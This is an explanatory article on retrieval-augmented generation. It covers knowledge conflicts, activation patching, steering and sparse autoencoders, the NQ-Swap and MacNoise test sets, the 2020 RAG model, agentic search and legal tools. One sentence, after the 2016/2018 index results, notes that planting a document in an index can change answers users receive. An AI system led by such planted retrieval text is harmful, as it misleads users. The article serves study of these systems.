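# Retrieval-augmented generation: how language models use external documents, and attempts to steer that use

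## Stored knowledge, supplied text and the tools for changing a model's activations

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model answers with those documents in its prompt. The answer can come from the documents or from what the model learned in training, and the two sometimes disagree. Researchers have measured which source the answer follows, looked for what inside the model determines this, and tried to change it by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

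When a large language model is asked "What is the capital of France?" with no other text, it answers "Paris". The word isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. If a passage (a piece of retrieved text) before the question says "The capital of France is Lyon", the model can also answer "Lyon", but only because the prompt contains it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set out terms for this situation in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Parametric knowledge, or "memory", is what a model can state from its weights alone. Contextual knowledge is what it can state only because it is in the prompt. A knowledge conflict occurs when the passage and the memory give different answers, as they do here.

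A false passage conflicts with a model's stored knowledge only if the model has stored a different answer. If the passage misstates the population of a village that the training data never mentioned, the model has no stored figure for it to contradict. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) separates questions for which a model has stored the correct answer from questions for which it has not, and treats a conflict as assured only in the first group. In the second, the altered passage may match a wrong answer the model has stored. The usual way to find out what a model has stored is to ask the question once with no passage. Two retrieved passages can also contradict each other, which *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes from a conflict between a passage and stored knowledge.

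When a supplied text conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, the answer a user would want depends on the request. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reader who asks a model about a newspaper opinion piece. The model should use the article to report its main argument, but rely more on stored knowledge to criticize that argument, because the article may present weak claims as established fact.

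### What happens inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that build up each prediction in layers. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for experiments on models, describe the process for readers outside the field. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum". It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B), and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for token position i and layer l as

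h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the running vector, a is what the layer's attention heads add and m is what its MLP adds. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. They call any vector that the model computes on the way an activation, to distinguish it from the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from only those positions to that position's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Much research links the MLPs to stored facts.

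In the French example, the word "Lyon" is in the passage, but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. Only attention can carry information from one position to the other, and some attention heads, which researchers call retrieval heads, do little besides copy text from the prompt into the answer. The model also needs attention to answer "Paris", because information about the word "France" must reach the end of the prompt. The division between heads that process supplied text and MLPs that store knowledge is therefore a useful simplification.

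After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The model outputs one token, adds it to the text and runs again. The vector at the last position of the prompt therefore determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer, which is why many experiments on knowledge conflicts intervene at that position.

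### Activation patching

An activation can contain information that the model never uses, so finding information there is weak evidence that it causes an answer. Activation patching tests causation directly. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs. The first uses a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The second uses a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the target prompt but overwrites one vector, at one layer and one position, with the vector saved from the first run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. In one demonstration, they copied the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt, and the prediction changed from Rome to Paris. Researchers normally repeat the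 third run for every layer and position and plot the results.

Meng and colleagues used a variant of the method to look for stored facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. They first ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. Keeping the noise, they restored one internal state to its original value. On average across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. When they restored only the MLP contributions around that site, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers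 recall properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in a second model, GPT-J, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further intervention studies that point to the MLPs. This is good evidence that these layers take part in recall, but weaker evidence about where an engineer should intervene. The subtitle of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between where tracing locates a fact and the results of editing it.

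The direction of a patch also affects what it can prove. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that copying a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a state from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that two attention heads can each copy "Lyon" into the answer without the other's help. Breaking either head alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that neither mattered. If the copying instead needs both heads, restoring either one alone changes nothing, and an experimenter who ran only the restoration test would reach the same wrong conclusion. Real models contain backup heads that become active when another head fails, and one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that these compensated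 for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

Activation patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can find the components that tell the two politicians apart. It will miss any component that makes the answer a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

Most patching experiments change one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines what such experiments leave undetermined. If patching a head changes the gap between the logits of two answers by 0.5, single-site patching cannot, in general, show whether that head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head had changed. When an experimenter patches the earlier head, the later one recomputes its output in response, and when the experimenter patches the later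 head, the earlier one keeps its normal output. The experiment therefore never tests states in which the earlier head has changed and the later one is held at an output other than the one it would recompute. For idealised linear connections, if the combined effect of two sites is a polynomial of degree three or less, it has ten independent terms, of which single-site patching determines seven. With five sites, it determines 16 of 56, leaving 71.4 percent undetermined.

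The problem may matter little in practice. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing interventions in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small and found that changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run. They call the result exploratory. It covers one connection in an old, small model and may not hold for interventions that change several layers of a larger model at once.

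### Steering with a difference of means

A patch takes its vector from one particular run. Activation steering adds the same vector to the residual stream in every run:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, sets how far and in which direction to push. A common way to find v is to collect two sets of runs that differ in the behaviour of interest, average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, applied this to knowledge conflicts as a baseline for their own method. They averaged the last-position activations from runs in which the model gave the passage's answer, did the same for runs in which it gave the answer from memory, then added the first average and subtracted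 the second.

Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and whose final step reads the first number as the logit of "Lyon" and the second as the logit of "Paris". In two runs that answered from the passage, the activations were (4, 2) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 3). In two runs that answered from memory they were (1, 3) and (3, 5), with mean (2, 4). The difference is

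v = (5, 3) − (2, 4) = (3, −1)

A new prompt produces h = (2, 5). "Paris" leads by three, and softmax over the two tokens gives "Lyon" a probability of about 5 percent. With α = 1 the activation becomes (5, 4), "Lyon" leads by one, and its probability rises to about 73 percent. With α = 0.5 the activation is (3.5, 4.5) and "Paris" still leads. The two tokens tie at α = 0.75, and "Lyon" leads above that value. A negative coefficient widens the lead of "Paris". With α = −1 the activation is (−1, 6), and "Paris" leads by seven.

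In a real network, the new activation passes through more layers before it reaches the logits, so the effect may not be linear in α. At α = 10, the toy activation would be (32, −5), far from anything in the four original runs. A real model given such an activation may produce nonsense. Experimenters therefore choose α by testing values on a separate set of questions.

Averaging cancels what varies from question to question, such as the country a question is about, but it keeps every other difference between the two sets of runs. If the passages happened to be longer in the runs where the model followed them, part of v will encode passage length. So even if a vector reliably flips answers, it may be unclear what the vector represents.

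### Sparse autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor precision of such edits to the way models store information. An ordinary activation packs many unrelated meanings into the same few thousand numbers, so a change made for one purpose disturbs others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations in a more separable form. It has an encoder and a decoder:

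z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ that sets negative values to zero. The result, z, is much longer than h (131,072 entries, compared with 4,096 for Llama 3 8B), and almost all its entries are zero for any given input. Each entry of z is the value of one SAE feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results to produce ĥ, an approximation of h.

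Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, give the training loss as

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + γ‖z‖₀

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the number of non-zero features, and the constant γ sets the size of the penalty for each. Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest features. Zhao and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind for Llama 2 7B on 10 billion tokens of text, which took about 300 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each layer. The loss does not include what a feature means, so researchers add a label such as "uses the passage" afterwards, based on the inputs that activate the feature or the effect of changing it.

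Changing a feature turns out to be steering under another name. Write d for the decoder direction of feature i, and raise that feature's value by α while leaving the others alone. The decoder's sum gains exactly one new term:

ĥ' = ĥ + αd

This is the steering formula with d in place of v. In the two-number model, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 5) can then be written as feature values 0, 3 and 2, since 3 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 5). Raising the first feature from 0 to 4 adds 4 × (1, 0) and gives (6, 5), which puts "Lyon" ahead.

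Zhao and colleagues add the change to the original activation, as in h' = h + αd, rather than to the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ. The reconstruction is never perfect, so feeding an edited version of it back into the model discards whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. They report that doing this brought accuracy to almost zero.

### NQ-Swap and MacNoise

Testing these tools on knowledge conflicts requires many passages that contradict what a model has learned. Experimenters often use two test sets, one of which is NQ-Swap. Longpre and colleagues devised the method behind it. They started with Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had asked, each with a passage that answers it. They used software to select the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and to replace every mention of that answer in the passage with a different answer.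 In their example, the altered passage on the First World War has the United States declaring war on Taiwan.

The swaps are easy to make but somewhat reduce the quality of the passages. In a sample where answers were replaced with other answers of the same type, human readers judged 84 percent of the altered passages grammatical, compared with 98 percent of the originals. They identified the intended answer in 82 percent of the altered passages and 91 percent of the originals.

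Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, objected that a swapped name often clashes with its surroundings. In their example, Patrick Denham replaces Roy Raymond as the founder of Victoria's Secret, but the passage still names his wife and co-founder as Gaye Raymond. A model might detect the change from the mismatch alone. For MacNoise, they had GPT-4 rewrite the evaluation passages so that they stayed relevant to the question and roughly the same length but no longer supported the true answer. In a sample they checked by hand, 27.5 percent of the plain name swaps clashed with their context and none of the rewrites did. About 45 percent of the rewrites were local edits, and 22 percent changed most of the passage. The others replaced a name consistently or added sentences to justify the new answer.

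In steering experiments, an answer on either set counts as following the context when it gives the replacement. This measures whether the model follows the passage, not whether its answer is true. The passage is false by construction, so a model that names Taiwan as America's enemy in 1917 is counted as a success. Descriptions of results can obscure this. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024), for example, describes an "accurate" model on a set of this kind as one that produces the substituted name. Hong and colleagues built MacNoise to test whether models resist altered passages, so they counted the original answer as correct. As the share of altered passages rose from none to 35 percent, GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions fell from 50.4 to 16.0 percent. An intervention that raises a model's score in a steering paper could therefore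 lower it under MacNoise's original scoring.

The obedience score is a sound test of whether an intervention shifts a model between its stored knowledge and the supplied text. Only a false passage shows clearly which source an answer came from, because a true passage and accurate stored knowledge give the same answer. Using the score to measure quality requires assuming that the passage should be followed, which Zhang and colleagues state among their limitations.

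Zhao and colleagues tested three models on the two sets without steering. Each prompt included three worked examples whose passages agreed with the model's memory, so the examples gave no hint about which source to choose. The figures are percentages of answers that exactly matched the answer in the passage or the one in the model's memory.

| Model | NQ-Swap, passage | NQ-Swap, memory | MacNoise, passage | MacNoise, memory |
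|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.7 | 22.2 | 62.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.7 | 26.6 | 69.4 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.0 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 17.1 |

All three models gave the passage's answer more often than their own, especially on the smoother MacNoise passages. On NQ-Swap, between 28 and 36 percent of answers matched neither. Longpre and colleagues had read 40 such answers from an earlier model, T5. Eight were variants of one of the two expected answers that the strict comparison had missed, and 19 named something not in the passage. The passage score can therefore rise because answers that previously matched neither now match the passage, as well as because answers that previously matched the model's own now do.

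The difference-of-means vector could steer the model towards either the passage or its memory. On NQ-Swap with Llama 3 8B, steering towards the passage raised the passage score from 42.7 to 51.9 percent, and steering towards memory raised the memory score from 26.6 to 37.9 percent. The passage score varied by about eight points with the choice of worked examples, so its 9.2-point gain is not much larger than that variation.

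Longpre and colleagues used a different measure, the memorization ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers, leaving out answers that match neither. By that formula, the Llama 3 8B figures give 26.6 / (26.6 + 42.7), or 38 percent, although Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. In 2021 they found that the ratio for T5 rose from below 15 percent to at least 50 percent as the model grew, on questions it had trained on or closely related ones. Because these models had recently been trained on the test material, the result is a poor guide to current general-purpose models.

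Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the test set is the same. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) gives a rate of 88 percent for Qwen3-8B on NQ-Swap, about twice the passage scores in the table. It checks which of two given answers the model assigns a higher probability, instead of having the model write an answer, so no answer can fall outside the pair. Zhang and colleagues keep only the questions that a model had answered from memory despite the passage, and they use another language model to judge the new answers. Because of that selection, their scores without steering lie between 0 and 3 percent, and the same models would score far higher on the full sets.

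## The 2020 retrieval-augmented model and the systems built since

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term for a model that combined a search program and a language model, trained together. The search program gave each retrieved passage a probability, which was used directly in calculating the probability of the answer. Most systems that now go by the name instead put all the passages into one prompt and let the language model weigh them.

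### The encoders, the index and the generator

Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. They used a document encoder, a transformer with 110 million parameters, to turn each passage z into a vector d(z), and stored the vectors in an index. A second encoder of the same size turns a question x into a vector q(x). The retriever scores a passage by taking the inner product of the two vectors, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A passage can score highly even if it shares few words with the question.

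The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes them only once. An approximate search then finds the highest-scoring passages without checking all 21 million. A softmax turns their scores into probabilities:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The generator was BART, a language model with 406 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues joined the question to one passage at a time and ran BART separately on each pair, so five passages produced five sets of probabilities for the next token. They tried two ways of combining them. RAG-Sequence works out the probability of the whole answer from each passage and then takes the weighted average:

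p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_<i)

RAG-Token takes the weighted average at every token and then multiplies the averages:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) p(y_i | x, z, y_<i)

Here y is the answer, y_i is its i-th token, and y_<i is the sequence of tokens before y_i. The sum runs over the retrieved passages and the product over the tokens of the answer.

Suppose the retriever returns two passages and the correct answer has two tokens. Passage A has probability 0.6, and BART assigns each token a probability of 0.9 given passage A. Passage B has probability 0.4, and BART assigns the first token 0.1 and the second 0.5 given passage B.

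RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.4 × (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.486 + 0.020 = 0.506

RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.58 × 0.74 = 0.429

Both methods give the first token a probability of 0.58, but they differ on the second. RAG-Sequence assumes that the whole answer comes from a single passage, so the first token is evidence about which passage that is. Passage A contributed 0.54 of the 0.58, so its weight rises from 0.6 to 0.93, and the second token gets a probability of about 0.87. RAG-Token uses the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at every step, so it gives the second token a probability of only 0.74.

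RAG-Token does better when an answer draws on two passages. Suppose an answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 given passage A, and 0.1 and 0.9 given passage B. If the passages have equal weight, the answer's probability is 0.09 under RAG-Sequence and 0.25 under RAG-Token.

Lewis and colleagues trained the model on pairs of questions and answers, without labelling the correct passage. They minimised −log p(y | x), and the retriever learned from the same loss. In the first example, passage A accounts for 0.486 of the total of 0.506, or 96 percent, although the retriever had given it only 60 percent. A training step on RAG-Sequence raises A's score in proportion to that difference and lowers B's equally. Lewis and colleagues updated the question encoder and BART but kept the document encoder fixed, because changing it would have required repeatedly recomputing the index.

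Both encoders came from DPR, an existing retriever already trained to find passages containing the answers to questions. Training the retriever further alongside BART still raised RAG-Sequence's score on development questions from Natural Questions, from 41.2 percent with the retriever frozen to 44.0 percent. With a standard keyword search in place of the retriever, the score was 31.8 percent. In early experiments on writing stories, however, joint training led the retriever to return the same documents whatever the input, and BART learned to generate text without using them.

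### What the model achieved in 2020

RAG-Sequence gave exactly the expected answer to 44.5 percent of the questions in the Natural Questions test set. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered from memory, scored 34.5 percent, or 36.6 percent with extra training aimed at facts. RAG-Sequence had about 626 million parameters in its three networks. The best earlier system with retrieval, which extracted answers word for word from passages, scored 41.5 percent. That system scored slightly higher than RAG-Sequence on the standard split of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with 57.9 percent to 56.8.

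The model also used knowledge stored in BART's parameters. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, it was still right 11.8 percent of the time, whereas a system that can only extract text from the passages would have scored zero.

Lewis and colleagues then tested whether they could update the model's answers by replacing the index. They built a second index from the December 2016 edition of Wikipedia and listed 82 world leaders who had been replaced between that edition and the one used for the original index. They asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

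| Index | Correct for leaders in 2016 | Correct for leaders in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were identical in all four conditions, so the change of index must have caused the change in the answers. Anyone who can plant a document in an index may therefore be able to change the answers users receive.

These results are dated. BART is tiny by present standards, and Lewis and colleagues trained it to answer from this retriever's passages, a step that developers of current systems usually skip. The old question sets have also become a poor test of retrieval. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the Wikipedia text behind these sets is older than the models that researchers now test, so part of every score comes from what the models learned in training.

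### What a present system does

Current systems, like the 2020 model, begin by splitting documents into passages, called chunks. A typical example is the baseline in *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026), which used 300-token chunks, each overlapping its neighbour by 20 percent, and retrieved at most five per question. The overlap reduces the damage when a boundary splits a thought. Some systems instead run the whole document through an encoder before averaging the token vectors within each chunk, so that a chunk's vector reflects the text around it.

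Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, as the document encoder did in 2020. The system stores the vectors in a database built for searching them. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring the performance of retrieval-augmented systems, supports five common vector databases, including Milvus and Elasticsearch. Many systems also build a keyword index. The usual keyword method, BM25, gives higher scores to chunks where the question's words occur often, and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection.

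When a question arrives, the system searches one index or both. Keyword search is safer for a part number, a surname or a line of code, but it fails when the question and the document use different words. Someone who asks how to leave a lease early may need a clause headed "premature termination", which an embedding search is more likely to find. Hybrid search runs both and merges the two ranked lists. One common method uses only each chunk's position in the lists, so it doesn't need to put two kinds of score on one scale.

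A reranker then reorders the candidates. The embedding model compresses each chunk before the question is asked, so it can't tailor the compression to the question. A reranker processes the question and a candidate together, which is more precise but too slow for a whole collection. Some systems use a dedicated network for this, and others prompt a language model to order the list.

The system puts the best chunks into a prompt with the question and some instructions, then sends the prompt to a language model. According to Tang, Li and colleagues, this is the default way to combine evidence with a model. It requires no change to the model's architecture, and a developer can do it with a commercial model whose weights they can't access.

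Many systems also have the model cite its sources. In one test from *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a long text with numbered lines and the question "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" Line 1,284 mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and brandade contains fish. The model should return the name and the line number, and the strictest score counts an answer as right only if both are correct.

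The line number helps a reader check the answer, but the model generates it like the rest of its output. The model may have been able to answer without the source and attached a suitable one. Tang, Li and colleagues attribute a correct answer to retrieval only if there is evidence that the model could not answer correctly without the passage and that the passage changed its answer. Researchers can test this by running the model again with the passage removed or replaced by one that contradicts it. An answer with a citation can also be wrong, as the errors of commercial legal research tools show.

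### What the single prompt hides

The 2020 model's probabilities can be used to calculate how much each passage contributed to each token. The calculation multiplies the passage's weight by the probability BART assigned to the token given that passage, then divides by the sum of these products over all passages. In the first example above, under RAG-Token, passage A contributed 93 percent (0.54 / 0.58) of the first token's probability and 73 percent (0.54 / 0.74) of the second's.

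Lewis and colleagues plotted these shares while the model wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. The first passage dominated when the model began the first title, and the second passage's share rose when it wrote "Sun". After the first token of each title, the shares evened out, which suggests that BART could finish the title whichever passage it had read. To check this, they gave "The Sun" to a BART model without retrieval, and it also completed the title. The passage had prompted the choice of book, but the model could complete the title from memory.

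A system that pastes k passages into one prompt computes something else:

p(y | x) = Π_i p(y_i | x, z_1, …, z_k, y_<i)

Systems that put all the passages in a single prompt no longer use the sum over passages or p(z | x). They use the retrieval scores to choose the passages and often to order them, then discard the scores. The model's attention heads and MLPs mix all the passages with the question and with stored knowledge. An engineer can read the attention weights, but no simple sum of them gives a passage's share of the answer. In the 2020 formula, an engineer can see directly that passage B contributes 0.020 of the total 0.506. To measure B's effect in a single prompt, the engineer has to delete B and run the model again, and the result may depend on which other passages remain.

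BART processed each passage separately, so it could not compare passages or draw a conclusion that needed a fact from each. A model that reads all the passages in one prompt can do both, and it needs only one run instead of several. RePlug applies the older arrangement to newer models by running the model on each document separately and averaging the output probabilities. This takes more computation and requires access to those probabilities.

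The loss is also limited, because the 2020 weights covered only the passages and not BART's memory, which the model could draw on in every run. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty "null document" to the retrieved set. Its weight would have indicated how far the model was answering from the question alone, but they dropped the document because it did not improve the results. The choice between text and memory was therefore already made inside the network in 2020, and researchers could see it only indirectly, in cases such as the Hemingway titles. The single prompt removed that indirect view as well. To find out what decides between the two sources, researchers now have to change the input and compare answers, or examine the activations.

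### Long prompts without retrieval

As of late 2026, the fixed pipeline of search, reranking and prompting remains the sensible default for simple questions over a large, stable collection. For a few documents, the main alternative is to skip the search and put them all in the prompt. By 2025, models such as Claude and Gemini offered context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of up to a million tokens, enough for several books.

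When the documents fit in the prompt, including them in full often works better than retrieval. Tang, Li and colleagues cite a comparison on standard question sets in which long prompts beat retrieval by 3.6 to 13.1 percent on average but took much more computation. In a standard transformer, doubling the prompt's length quadruples the computation for attention.

Banerjee and colleagues investigated why retrieval falls behind, using 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. One cause is that many questions need several facts, and a retriever is far more likely to find at least one of them than all of them. If a search has an independent 80 percent chance of finding each of three facts, it will find at least one 99 percent of the time but all three only 51 percent of the time. Another cause is that splitting documents into chunks removes information about where each chunk came from.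 For example, a question about the data used by "Smith et al." is hard to match with a paragraph from the middle of the paper that doesn't mention Smith.

The design of their comparison on news articles favours long prompts, because these always contained every article needed for the answer, plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609 articles. The comparison also covers only 50 questions. It measures how much worse the answers are when retrieval fails, but it cannot show how a long prompt would perform with the whole collection, which at 1.2 million tokens would not fit in a million-token window.

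A longer prompt does not resolve conflicts between the text it contains and what the model learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly and how often they also cited the right lines. The gap between the two was wider when the text contradicted what the model had learned.

### Agents that run their own searches

In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance when to search and how often, and a single poor query can spoil the answer. An agent is a language model that makes these decisions as it goes. It searches, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. Tang, Li and colleagues call retrieval "agentic" only when the model controls this sequence, which excludes a program that always searches three times.

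*A-RAG* (2026) describes an agent with two familiar kinds of search tool, one for keywords and one for embeddings. The keyword tool's instructions recommend short, specific terms like "Albert Einstein" over descriptions like "the person who invented the telephone", because the tool matches words literally.

Other agents work without a search index, using command-line tools such as grep, which lists every line containing a given string or pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, compared the two approaches on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that take many steps of research in a fixed collection. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0 percent correctly with an embedding retriever and 80.0 percent with command-line tools, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Most of the gain came from making better use of the relevant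 documents the agent found, rather than from finding more of them. For instance, the agent searched within a file for a name and read the lines around it.

This kind of agent suits a folder of files that changes daily, since nobody has to rebuild an index. Li, Zhang and colleagues accept that indexes remain effective for large, static collections. *GrepSeek* (2026) reports that direct search with strong models can take up to an hour per question, and trains smaller models to do the search. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) proposes guiding grep with a measure of relevance, because a line can contain the search string but be unrelated to the question.

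The evidence that grep beats embeddings is less general than some paper titles imply. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 116 questions about long chat histories in *Is Grep All You Need?*. When search results went straight into the prompt, grep scored higher than embeddings in all ten combinations of model and harness, the software that runs an agent's loop. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 percent with grep and 83.6 percent with embeddings in one harness, and 76.7 and 75.0 percent in another, so the harness mattered at least as much as the search method. When the harness wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open, embeddings scored higher in five of the ten combinations.

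Several details weaken the result further. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions favour literal matching, because they often ask for an exact date or a stated preference. Their own harness also put 15 results from embedding search into the prompt before the agent began, so its grep scores do not come from grep alone. What appears to be the same condition scored 76.7 percent in the first experiment and 94.0 percent in the second, so a lead of a few points means little. In the older test by Subramanian and colleagues, which used Claude 3 Sonnet, a keyword-searching agent averaged 91 percent of the conventional pipeline's correctness score across five sets of documents.

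Repeated searching helps only when a question needs it. Tang, Li and colleagues cite timings from an earlier system that sorted questions by difficulty. Answering directly took 0.35 seconds, retrieving once took 3.08 seconds, and retrieving over several rounds took 27.18 seconds. Using several rounds on questions that needed only one made answers slower and worse.

An agent also chooses between memory and text earlier than a fixed pipeline does. If it doesn't search, it relies on memory without seeing any passage that could contradict it, and models are bad at predicting what they can answer correctly from memory. If it does search, the results usually go into its prompt, and how the model weighs them against its memory is still hidden.

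### Parametric RAG

Parametric RAG puts the document into the weights. It remains a research method, and Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a careful account of its strengths and costs. In the main version, a language model writes a paraphrase of each document and three questions with answers. Training on this material produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of numbers that the system can add to the model's weights and later remove. When a question arrives, the system retrieves documents as usual but adds up their adapters, Δθ_1 to Δθ_k, and answers from the question alone:

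y = argmax P(y | q; θ + Δθ_1 + … + Δθ_k)

Here q is the question and θ the model's original weights. The prompt stays short, however long the documents are.

The adapters store less than the text contains. Tang, Wu and colleagues had a language model generate 600 questions and answers from news articles published in 2025, which the models under test could not have seen in training. They supplied the right passages directly so that search errors could not affect the results. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, answered 15.8 percent of the questions correctly without any documents, 20.3 percent with the adapters alone, and 69.8 percent with the text alone in the prompt. With both, it answered 77.2 percent correctly, so the adapters helped even when the model could read the passage.

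Earlier studies had reported that adapters alone beat text. Tang, Wu and colleagues trace this partly to the scoring, which measured word overlap between an answer and the expected one. In their example, where the expected answer is "her nose", a reply of exactly those words scores 1.0, while one adding that the woman also lost some teeth scores 0.33, although both are right. When they counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected one, the adapters' advantage was no longer consistent. A faster variant, in which a second network produces the adapter without training on the document, did no better on the news questions than using no documents.

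Storage is a serious obstacle. An adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes about 6.7 megabytes, so storing one for each of the 21 million passages in the 2020 index would take about 141 terabytes. The original index fitted in about 100 gigabytes of memory. Current software also swaps adapters slowly, which cancels the time saved by the shorter prompt.

However, parametric RAG changes how models handle a knowledge conflict. Tang, Wu and colleagues tested models on 900 questions whose passages contained plausible but false substitutions, and made adapters from the same passages. The models gave the false answer more often with the adapters alone than with no documents, but less often than with the text alone. All three models gave it most often when they had both the text and the adapters. The adapter had moved part of the passage's content into the weights, so the model's stored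 knowledge conflicted less with the prompt.

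## Legal research tools: the errors that remain after retrieval

Legal research is a hard test for retrieval because lawyers need answers that are correct and that cite sources a court will accept. In late 2023 and early 2024, the long-dominant American legal database companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, launched research assistants that use retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products and found that between 17 and 33 percent of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point.

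### The queries and the scoring

Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis's collection of cases, statutes, regulations and commentary. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, searches a similar collection. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, Magesh and colleagues put the same queries to GPT-4 without retrieval. They ran all the tests between March and May 2024.

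Of the 202 queries, 80 were general research questions, such as problems from bar exam practice books. Another 70 concerned law that differs between jurisdictions or had recently changed, and 30 were about simple facts, such as the year of a decision. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. Magesh and colleagues registered the list before the evaluation, so they could not select queries after seeing which the products failed.

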